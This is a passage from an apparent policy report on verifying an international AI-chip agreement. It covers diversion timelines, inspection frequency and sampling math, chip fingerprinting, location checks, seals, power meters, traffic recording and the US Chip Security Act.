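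Other critics worry that a new learning method might suddenly make it possible to run a dangerous system on modest hardware, which would leave chip inspections of little use. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, so 1.5 million H100s could already match the operations of more than a million brains. The group answers that people have long thought about brainlike designs without success, and that sudden leaps using much less computing than the frontier have been rare. That is a fair reason to think such a leap is unlikely in any given year, but a weaker reason to think none will happen during an agreement that has to last for decades.

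### Why the interval gets shorter

Better algorithms also shorten the conversion time when a party knows exactly what to train. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 90 days today will take 30 days on the same chips a year from now. Installation does not speed up in the same way, and the table adds 19 days for it, the time that passed at Colossus between the first rack and the first training run.

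| Time from now | Training run | Installation and training |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 days | 109 days |
| 1 year | 30 days | 49 days |
| 2 years | 10 days | 29 days |
| 3 years | 3 days | 22 days |

Within three years, most of the time between diversion and danger is spent installing the chips, a step that an operator would skip by misusing chips where they are already installed. A 90-day inspection schedule would suit the first training run but be far too slow for the last.

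Ten thousand H100s will take as long to reach a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2029 as they do now, but the model they produce will be more capable. An inspectorate that measured only the time to the limit would therefore miss that the chips were reaching the dangerous capability sooner.

The threefold rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to dividing the computing needed by about 5.3 a year at the fastest rate and 1.8 at the slowest. After a year, the 90-day run would take 17 days at the fastest rate and 50 at the slowest.

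A more basic dispute is whether one rate applies to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested some innovations in small models and surveyed the literature on others. Together, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain over the same period, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier work. The team attributed most of the difference to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which underlies today's language models and whose advantage grows with the amount of computing.

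If they are right, the interval shrinks more slowly for a party with few chips than for one with many. This favours the AI Futures Project's view that a hidden project would fall far behind, and makes a sudden leap on modest hardware seem less likely. But the data end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so neither study shows how quickly the newest methods are improving. Until someone measures that rate, an inspectorate would be unwise to assume that improvement is slower than threefold.

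### When AI does some of the research

AI could shorten the interval further by helping find better algorithms. *AI 2040* assumes that AI makes AI research 1.2 times as fast in 2027, as a reader noted in the AI Futures Project's discussion. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would become 3.7-fold, and the 90-day run would take 24 days a year later instead of 30. At twice the speed, the gain would be ninefold and the run would take 10 days.

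Those are upper estimates for a given speed of research, because experiments still need chips. An AI that writes an experiment in a minute doesn't make the experiment run any faster. A developer short of computing power would therefore gain less from such an AI than one short of ideas.

*AI 2040* assumes that monitoring would stop a hidden project from secretly using the best lawful models for research, so the project would have to split its own chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 H100s, 500,000 chips could run about 31,000 copies, but none would be left for experiments. Half the chips could still run more than 15,000 copies, each able to work on several tasks at once, so the project would more likely run short of chips for experiments than of AI researchers.

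The estimate therefore depends heavily on when the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal takes effect about a year before AI can do all of a developer's programming. The group considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal comes later, when a party could secretly keep using a model that already automates much of the research. The scenario's 13-year estimate would then be much too long, and more accurate chip counts would not correct it.

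### How often to revise the interval

The IAEA has had little need to revise its significant quantities, because the amount of material a bomb needs changes little with the designer's skill. Cochran cites estimates that an advanced designer needs half as much plutonium as a beginner for the same explosion. By contrast, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the computing needed for a given AI capability halves in under eight months.

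How often an inspectorate should revise its figures depends on how large an error it can accept. If progress is threefold a year, an interval that was right when inspectors set it would be 25% too long in less than two and a half months and twice as long as it should be after 7.6 months. After a year it would be three times as long as it should be, which is the limit of the IAEA's tolerance.

A review every six months would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the inspectorate planned for the conversion time expected at the end of each period. With threefold progress a year, a conversion time of 30 days at one review will fall to about 17 days by the next, so the inspectorate should plan for 17 from the start. At the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' interval, it would fall to 13. With annual reviews and threefold progress, the inspectorate would have to plan for 10 days, so reviewing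 every six months would spare operators some unnecessary inspections.

The inspectorate would also need the power to shorten the interval between reviews, because a new training method or the publication of an unusually capable model could suddenly make the last estimate obsolete. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and within three months it had moved them to earlier dates.

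Frequent revision is harder for a treaty body than for a forecasting group, because a government that dislikes inspections can delay every change. Negotiators could avoid some of this delay by agreeing to shorten the inspection interval automatically at each review unless the technical staff showed that progress had slowed. A deadlock would then lead to more frequent inspections.

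## How often chips would have to be inspected

Negotiators need a first set of inspection intervals before they can agree to shorten them at each review. The IAEA's table of conversion times has a row for each form of nuclear material, but a table for chips needs a row for each amount of work the diverter still has to do, because the same 10,000 H100s could become dangerous within hours or only after several months.

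### A table of conversion times for chips

The estimates below are for 10,000 diverted H100s, which take one to three weeks to install in a ready hall. The full training run is 10²⁵ FLOP, done with the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Starting point | Chips used in place | Chips moved, one step after another | Chips moved, steps overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model exists | Minutes to hours | 1–3 weeks | About a day for the first copy |
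| Model needs $1 million to $10 million of post-training | 2–17 days | 9–38 days | 5–27 days |
| Full run, method known | 12 days | 19–33 days | 15–22 days |
| Research needed first | 53–125 days | 60–146 days | 56–135 days |

The third column adds the full installation time to the time needed for the work that follows. The last column assumes that technicians install chips at a steady rate and that each chip starts work as soon as it is installed, so the average chip loses only half the installation time. The smallest post-training run would finish before a one-week installation was complete, on about the fifth day.

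How much the steps overlap depends on the work. Copies of a finished model can start one by one, and most experiments are small enough to run on the first few racks. A large training run works best on a complete cluster, but it can start on part of one and expand, as xAI's first run at Colossus probably did. But the final run cannot start until experiments have settled its design, and post-training cannot begin until there is a model to work on.

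Counting chips shows only whether any are missing, so counts must be frequent enough to meet the deadlines for moved chips. To catch misuse of chips that stay in place, inspectors must check what the chips have been computing, often enough to meet the shorter deadlines in the second column. For a full run by a known method, the deadline is 15 days for moved chips and 12 days for chips misused in place.

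These figures come from the low end of each range, which is also where Cochran would set the nuclear goals. The research row is safe to use only if inspectors are confident that the party has not already learned the method from someone else.

### From conversion time to visiting schedule

Unlike the IAEA's detection times, a schedule meant to prevent a dangerous model has to leave time to respond. Let τ be the conversion time and *R* the time needed to confirm a loss and stop the work. In the worst case, the chips leave just after a visit and inspectors notice at the next one. Fixed visits must therefore come at most

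τ − *R*

apart. If τ is 30 days and *R* is 20, inspectors have to come every 10 days. If *R* is longer than τ, no schedule is fast enough, and even inspectors who lived at the site would raise the alarm too late.

The next table applies this to the low end of each range. "None" means that no schedule of visits would work.

| Case | τ | Longest interval if *R* is 3 days | If *R* is 10 days | If *R* is 20 days |
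|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, chips in place | Under a day | None | None | None |
| $1 million of post-training, chips moved | 5 days | 2 days | None | None |
| Full run, chips in place | 12 days | 9 days | 2 days | None |
| Full run, chips moved | 15 days | 12 days | 5 days | None |
| Research needed, chips in place | 53 days | 50 days | 43 days | 33 days |

Responding faster helps as much as inspecting more often. For a full run on moved chips, cutting the response time *R* from 10 days to 3 lets inspectors visit every 12 days instead of every 5, which reduces the number of visits by more than half.

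Visits every five days would be far more frequent than nuclear inspections. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The same number of visits would cover only 41 data centers at five-day intervals.

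Inspectors could be stationed permanently at the largest sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and watched every truck that left. A similar team at a data center could notice the removal of 10,000 chips the same day, but watching the gate would not reveal a forbidden training run inside.

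All these intervals assume that a single visit would certainly expose the diversion. If each visit has only a 50% chance of doing so, inspectors need four visits in the available time for a 94% chance of exposing it. With τ at 30 days and *R* at 20, they would have to visit every two and a half days instead of every ten.

### Visits at random times

Inspectors can also come at unpredictable times. If visits are completely random, at an average rate of λ per day, the probability of at least one within τ days is

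1 − e^(−λτ).

For a 90% chance of a visit within 30 days, inspectors have to come every 13 days on average. If the response takes 20 of those 30 days, the visit has to fall within the first 10, and the average interval drops to 4.3 days.

When inspectors can visit often enough to meet a deadline, fixed visits therefore meet it with fewer inspections than random ones. Ignoring response time, a fixed visit every 30 days guarantees an inspection within 30 days of a diversion, with less than half as many visits as the random schedule needs for a 90% chance. Random timing helps when inspectors cannot visit that often. If visits average one every 90 days, random timing gives a 28% chance of an inspection in the 30 days after a diversion. Under a fixed 90-day schedule, an operator can time the diversion so that no visit falls in those 30 days.

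Inspectors can do better by spreading out their visits. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, divide the year into periods as long as the critical time, within which inspectors have to detect a violation. They link the critical time to the IAEA's conversion time. In their model, a violation starts at the beginning of a period, and only an inspection at the end of that period catches it in time. If inspectors choose *k* of *L* periods at random, they catch the violation in time with probability *k*/*L*. Four visits spread over twelve 30-day periods give 33%, slightly better than 28%, because two visits never fall in the same period.

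However, an operator who knows the yearly quota can safely act once it is used up, for example in October if all four visits came by September. If inspectors chose their four periods at random, there would be a 67% chance that the last period of the year had no inspection, and the operator would know this in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic model by Melvin Dresher in which the inspected party can count the visits. The inspectors' best strategy is to decide at random in each period whether to inspect, with odds that depend on how many periods and inspections remain. An inspectorate could avoid the problem by having no quota, so that past visits would not help the operator predict future ones.

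### When a chance of detection is enough to deter

A 33% chance of detection may be enough if the aim is to discourage a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts inspections as a deterrent when a party expects to gain less from cheating than from complying. Under the simplest assumptions in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, without false alarms, this requires

*k*/*L* > 1 / (*q*(1 + *b*/*d*)),

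where *q* is the probability that a timely inspection exposes the violation, *b* is what the violator loses if caught in time, and *d* is what it gains otherwise.

Their example is a museum with night watchmen. A theft takes fifteen minutes and the shift lasts twelve hours, so the shift has 48 fifteen-minute periods. If a thief would lose three times as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, and a watchman never misses a theft in progress, the watchmen have to inspect during a quarter of the periods to deter theft. That is twelve rounds a night, or one an hour.

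How often chips must be inspected depends on how much a government or company thinks the forbidden model is worth. If the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating, inspectors have to cover more than half the periods. If the gain is ten times the loss, they have to cover eleven out of twelve, which is close to inspecting every period. And if the loss and gain are equal but an inspection has only a 50% chance of exposing the violation, even inspecting every period would not make cheating a loss on average. Nobody can measure the ratio of gain to loss, *b*/*d*, for a government that believes superintelligence would decide its future, so an inspectorate should not assume the ratio is low.

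*A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) analyses a similar problem for stores of many identical items, which resemble a hall full of chips. Inspecting such stores also produces false alarms, for instance when a chip is away for repair. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) studied a nuclear plant that receives two unannounced visits a year and concluded that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing the dates, even though clearing them up takes effort.

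### What surprise is worth

Other inspection games have no deadline. In Avenhaus and Canty's *Playing for time* (2005), the violator's gain grows steadily until inspectors detect the violation, so inspectors try to detect it quickly. Steady growth fits some uses of diverted chips better than a deadline does. For example, a party running copies of an existing model gains more the longer it runs them.

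In these games, how much surprise helps inspectors depends on whether the operator sees their visits before acting. Suppose inspectors make *k* visits during the year, check thoroughly at the end, and never miss a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger's results imply that an operator who sees each visit before deciding what to do can keep a violation undetected for an average of 1/(*k* + 1) of a year. If the operator has to choose the date of the violation in advance, the average falls to about 1/(2*k* + 2/3) of a year.

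| Visits during the year | Average time undetected if the operator sees visits | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 11 | 30 days | 16 days |

When there are many visits, hiding them from the operator helps almost as much as doubling their number. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) also finds that a violator does worse when it cannot observe the inspections, and that a smaller penalty is then enough to deter it.

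But the operator of a data center will usually know when inspectors have arrived, and keeping the dates secret does not shorten the average time to detection if the operator sees the visits. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that inspectors could do just as well by announcing evenly spaced dates in advance. This is consistent with the 28% chance from random quarterly visits, because random timing makes some gaps shorter and others longer. The average stays the same, but some visits fall within a deadline that visits on a fixed schedule would always miss.

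Inspectors would gain the full advantage only from checks that the operator cannot see, such as reading a chip's records remotely. They might gain part of it when chips have to move, because a party that has booked trucks, crews and a hall for a particular week may be unable to wait until after the next visit.

### How many chips to check

As in the plutonium store, inspectors have to check enough items as well as arrive on time, and a data center can hold 100,000 chips or more. If *m* of *M* chips are missing and inspectors pick chips at random from the register, the number of checks needed to find at least one gap with probability *p* is

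*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*/*M*).

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need about 230 checks to have a 90% chance of finding that a chip is missing. If 16 out of 100,000 are missing, they need about 14,400 checks for the same chance, or about 13,400 if they never check the same chip twice.

What matters is the fraction missing. The same 230 checks are enough for a 1% loss from a small data center or from the whole world's stock. For small losses at the 90% level, the number is about 2.3 times *M*/*m*:

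- **10,000 missing from a data center with 100,000:** 22 checks by the exact formula.
- **10,000 missing from a world stock of 50 million:** about 11,500 checks, drawn from the entire register.
- **16 missing from a data center with 100,000:** about 14,400 checks.

A large, abrupt diversion is easy to find once inspectors are at the right site. Inspectors would have to check more chips at one data center to detect the loss of 16 H100s, enough to run one copy of a trillion-weight model, than they would have to check worldwide to detect the loss of 10,000. They would also have to confirm that each chip they check is real and works, since prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case showed auditors replicas.

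Inspectors can, to some extent, make fewer visits by checking more items each time. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a store with 100 items, where a violator has to falsify three. To keep the average time to detection at 2.9 months, inspectors could make four visits a year and check 40 items each time (160 checks in total), or make seven visits and check 18 (126 in total). Five visits with 28 checks each cost the least if the overhead of a visit is 8 to 20 times the cost of checking one item. Reading a serial number costs little compared with sending a team to a data center, so chip inspectors would probably prefer fewer visits with larger samples, as far as the deadline allowed.

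### Taking a few chips at a time

Repeated sampling works well against protracted diversion, because a stolen chip is still missing at the next visit. Suppose an operator removes 100 chips a month from a data center with 100,000, and inspectors check a random sample of 230 at the end of each month. The first visit has a 21% chance of detecting a missing chip. By the fourth visit, the combined chance is 90%, and 400 chips are missing. If the operator removes 16 chips a month instead, the combined chance doesn't pass 90% until the eleventh visit, when 176 chips are missing.

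In the first case, if every stolen chip started work at once, the 400 chips would have done 30,000 chip-days of computing after four months. That is far fewer than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs, which is about 290,000 chip-days at 40% of peak speed, or about 117,000 with the faster arithmetic. The main danger is that an operator passes off stolen chips as broken, so the inspectorate would have to insist on seeing failed chips before removing them from the register.

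*Recursive Inspection Games* also covers a series of thefts in which the thief gains most by completing the series, for example by collecting enough nuclear material for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspectors' best strategy does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which they would not know. The model assumes that inspectors can detect a theft only in the period when it happens. This is too pessimistic for missing chips, but it fairly describes forbidden computing on declared chips that keep no record of their past use.

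### Checking what the chips have done

Shavit proposes giving every chip such a record. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy where the operator cannot change it.
2. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. For every fingerprint, the operator has to show which run produced it.
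3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They confirm the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. Tests on a computer that both sides trust establish whether the operator's training record could have produced those weights, without revealing the model to the inspectors.

Inspectors can expose a forbidden run by finding its fingerprint on a single chip. Inspecting the same sample of chips can also reveal theft, because an operator cannot produce a chip they have removed.

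The number of chips to inspect in each detection period is

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*F*/(*atC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fD*)))] × *D*/*t*.

Here *F* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is what one chip computes in a day, *t* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips in the stock. *F*/(*at*) is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing by *C* gives their share of the stock. The other bracket is the probability that a chip has stored at least one fingerprint during the detection period of *D* days, at *f* fingerprints a day. If *f* is 0.1 and *D* is 30, this probability is 95%.

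When the run uses only a small share of the stock, the length of the run cancels out. For a 90% chance of detection with these settings, the formula reduces to

checks per year ≈ 885 × *C* / (*F*/*a*),

where *F*/*a* is the size of the run in chip-days. A violator who uses half as many chips for twice as long halves the chance that any one check finds one of them, but inspectors get twice as many rounds of checks. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Spreading it over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

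For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, an owner of 1,000 H100s would face seven checks a year and an owner of 100,000 would face 771. But several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run, so an international inspectorate would have to sample the world's chips as one stock. Shavit assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that it would need 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the IAEA in 2021.

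Shavit assumed a future stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, but the actual stock is reaching about 50 million at the end of 2026, so the table repeats the calculation for 50 million. The result is the same whether the computing power is in many slow chips or fewer fast ones, because it depends only on the product of *C* and *a*.

| Size of run to detect | Checks per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each |
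|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 380,000 | 380 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 | 38 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3,800 | 4 |

The 380 inspectors needed for the 10²⁵ limit would still be affordable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, for a total of $30 million to $50 million a year. People who can judge a training record may cost much more, since senior engineers at leading AI companies can earn $500,000 to $3 million. The workload would also grow with the stock, so if the stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, the same limit would then need 950 inspectors.

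The true numbers could easily be twice as high. Shavit assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and a violator who trained with 8-bit arithmetic would need half the chip-days, which would double the number of checks needed. The scheme is also only guaranteed to catch runs of at least twice *F*, because a fingerprint from before the limit doesn't show a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. To be sure of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to set *F* to half of that, which would double the checks again.

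A more serious obstacle is that the chips need suitable hardware and software. Shavit warned in 2023 that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that their owners might be unable to add them. The inspectorate would also have to exempt chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, until it could reliably distinguish that work from training. A violator would try to use the exempt chips for training.

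### Catching a run before it ends

The 380,000 checks would expose a forbidden run only after it had ended. Shavit's method for catching one earlier is to look for runs that have reached a fraction of the limit, which requires continuous sampling. How much work that adds depends on how fast the violator can train.

If confirmation and response take four days, inspectors must find the 12-day run on 10,000 H100s by day 8. They might treat a run as suspicious once it is a quarter complete, on day 3. That leaves five days to find it, so they would need a new round of checks every five days. The run uses one chip in 5,000 of the world's stock. If every chip inspectors sampled held a recent fingerprint, each round would take 11,500 checks, or 840,000 a year. But with one fingerprint every ten days, only 39% of the chips in the run would have stored one within five days. That raises the total to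 2.1 million checks a year, which would take about 2,100 inspectors.

Taking fingerprints more often would remove most of that extra work. If each chip stored one a day, 99% of them would have stored at least one in time. However, a chip pauses briefly for each fingerprint, and the rest of the cluster may have to wait for it. At any moment, many lawful runs would also be a quarter complete, so inspectors would need to know which runs had permission to continue and where they were due to stop.

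A run on 100,000 H100s would need fewer checks per round, about 1,150, because it uses one chip in 500. But it could finish in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to draw the sample, reach chips all over the world and read them within hours, several times a day. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main safeguard for AI, with site visits as a backup. For clusters of this size, site visits could not replace continuous monitoring, however often they were scheduled.

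## Detecting diversion between inspections

When inspectors can't practically visit often enough, they need equipment that records what happens while they are away. The IAEA has long used such equipment. In the earlier example of the plutonium store, an electronic seal that signaled when someone opened it could have alerted inspectors on the day of the theft, thirty days before their next visit.

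### Seals, cameras and instruments in nuclear plants

The IAEA uses several kinds of equipment to track material between visits, and they differ in how soon they could reveal that some has been removed.

| Equipment | What it records | When inspectors could learn of a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Passive seal, without electronics | Whether anyone has opened the container | At the next visit, or later if the seal has to go to headquarters |
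| Active seal, with electronics | Each opening and closing | At the next visit, or soon after the opening if the seal reports remotely |
| Camera | Activity around the material | When someone reviews the images |
| Unattended radiation detector | Material passing through a doorway, or fuel leaving a reactor | When someone reviews the data |
| Near-real-time system | Mismatches between the instruments and the operator's declarations | Soon after the event, automatically |

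A passive seal makes the next visit quicker but does not reveal diversion any sooner. Remote transmission saves far more time. In the 1980s, inspectors reviewed film from spent fuel ponds every two to three months. Staff at headquarters can now review transmitted images without travelling, if the state has agreed to the connection.

The equipment can also send regular reports on whether it is working. The IAEA wants these reports so that it can repair a failure or respond to tampering in time to meet its timeliness goals.

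Near-real-time systems can even hold up an operation until the monitoring data match the operator's declaration. Before an operator welds shut a canister of spent fuel for long-term storage, for example, software can check that the instruments recorded the same movements the operator declared. An AI agreement could similarly let an operator start a large training run only after monitoring equipment had confirmed the operator's declaration.

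Workers sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove that anyone took anything. The IAEA expects to be told of the break by the fastest means available, and inspectors then verify the nuclear material again to check whether any is missing. Where verifying it again would be difficult, the agency normally uses two measures together so it can still rely on one if the other fails.

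Recounting chips would not show what they had computed while a camera was not working, so an inspectorate would have to limit the total unmonitored computing across all gaps in monitoring rather than judge each gap separately. With the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days without monitoring, and a site with 100,000 could do so in 28 hours.

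### Checking where chips are

The chip counterpart of an active seal is a location check. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method depends on keeping the key secret, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies as the main security issue.

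With hourly checks, an inspectorate could learn within an hour or two that chips had stopped replying. It would then have to distinguish theft from ordinary faults. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a site with 100,000 chips would have about two faults an hour, so it would be obvious if 10,000 chips stopped replying together. But a power cut could also cause this, so someone would have to investigate. Avellar suggests using location checks first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

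Location checks provide little information about chips in transit or storage, so an inspectorate could set a deadline for each new chip's first reply. The checks also cannot detect a move within the area consistent with a chip's reply time, or a forbidden computation on chips that have not moved.

The industry's public and private statements differ on whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

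### The Chip Security Act

The requirements in dispute come from the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. By November, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill.

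The act had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The act would not necessarily require location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, quotes the committee's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have a year after enactment to require one, up from 180 days in the original bill. A June amendment by Huizenga (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also allows a year. If the act passed this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

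For a treaty inspectorate, the act would leave two large gaps:

- It covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.
- It sets no timeliness goal. Companies would have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but the committee's text allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first and gives no number of days.

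Rehman also points out that the department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but would not have to. Such a record would give a later treaty a starting inventory.

### Sealed racks and cameras

Cameras are the easiest measure to introduce. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. This work could start as soon as governments granted access. If people or software monitored the footage live, they could raise an alarm within minutes of the first server leaving.

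Seals would be harder to use on servers than on plutonium, because technicians have to open racks for repairs. At the failure rate used above, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 faults a day. If the chips sat in racks of 72 and every fault meant opening a rack, each rack would need a new seal about once a month. Technicians can fix many faults remotely, so seals would need replacing less often than that, but an inspectorate would still have to deal with many legitimate openings.

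Researchers also propose enclosures that detect tampering with servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists designing and manufacturing these enclosures among the unsolved problems. Seals and cameras, like location checks, could show that chips had moved, but not what they were computing.

### Power meters

Switching off 10,000 H100s would cut a site's power consumption by about 10 megawatts, and a power meter would show the drop almost immediately. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is a tenth of the total, and the end of a large lawful job could cause a similar drop.

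It is much harder to tell from power use whether a chip is training a forbidden model or doing something permitted. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, although temporary access to the operator's code would help. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors instead use power readings to estimate how much computing a site has done, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. This needs accurate models of how much power each job should use, which researchers have yet to develop.

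Power meters are far better at confirming that chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend switching off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and checking continuously that it stays off. A hall with 10,000 chips switched off should draw far less than 10 megawatts, so a meter could trigger an alarm within minutes of someone starting them.

### Recording network traffic

Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves a data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the connections between a cluster and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

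1. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of each batch of data that passes through.
2. The inspectorate receives only the fingerprints. The operator can watch that link to make sure that nothing else gets out.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work could have produced them.

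The recording is immediate, but inspectors learn of a violation only when they audit the recording. Weekly audits could in principle meet the 12-day deadline for a full training run in place, but they would be too slow if a dangerous model already exists.

The device is meant to stop an operator from getting results out unnoticed. It would monitor only the outside connections, so it would not directly show what the chips were doing. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could still smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making a model's outputs exactly reproducible would greatly reduce the leakage, because auditors could then rerun the work and compare the results.

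So far the team has only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A single data-center connection commonly carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,000 times as much. Others have built equipment that processes traffic at that speed for similar purposes. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

### Which deadlines the equipment could meet

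The table compares these measures with the shortest deadlines for 10,000 H100s: 15 days for a full run on moved chips, 12 days for one on chips left in place, and hours for a dangerous model that already exists.

| Measure | Chips moved | Full run in place | Existing model in place | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Alarm within hours | No alarm | No alarm | Not required by law; readiness disputed |
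| Cameras and sealed racks | Alarm within minutes | No alarm | No alarm | Cameras available; tamper-proof enclosures need development |
| Power meters | Ambiguous alarm within minutes | Reliable only if the chips should be off | Reliable only if the chips should be off | Meters available; methods for identifying jobs unproven |
| Traffic recording | Connection goes quiet | Alarm at the next audit | Probably too late | Simulated in software |

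Inspectors could therefore quickly detect the removal of chips with fairly ordinary equipment, but they have no proven way to detect forbidden computing within hours. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify chip use in several independent ways, but that the technical methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. Their study also covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, a much slower violation than a 12-day training run.

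Until better monitoring exists, an agreement could slow the misuse of chips that stay in place. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for instance, could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group could send out only enough data for a running model's text. Using the faster arithmetic, 128 H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To go faster, an operator would have to rewire the hall, and cameras could record the work. The limits would not delay a party that only wanted to run an existing model.

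### Finding chips after they have gone

If inspectors miss the removal, they may still find the building where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy covers how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove the heat, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

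The paper concludes that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. According to the paper, undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if their operators actively conceal them, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

The 10,000 figure depends on one study of satellite images. Joshua Clymer's data-center classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10, so the true limit could be nearer 3,000 H100-equivalents than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable site, that intelligence agencies may do better than public research, and that their estimates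 for concealed sites are very uncertain. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could limit a search before the technology does.

A search method that finds most sites may still not find a particular one in time. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads. Electricity records could shorten the list, but inspectors couldn't use them alone to tell AI from other uses with similarly steady consumption, such as cryptocurrency mining. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

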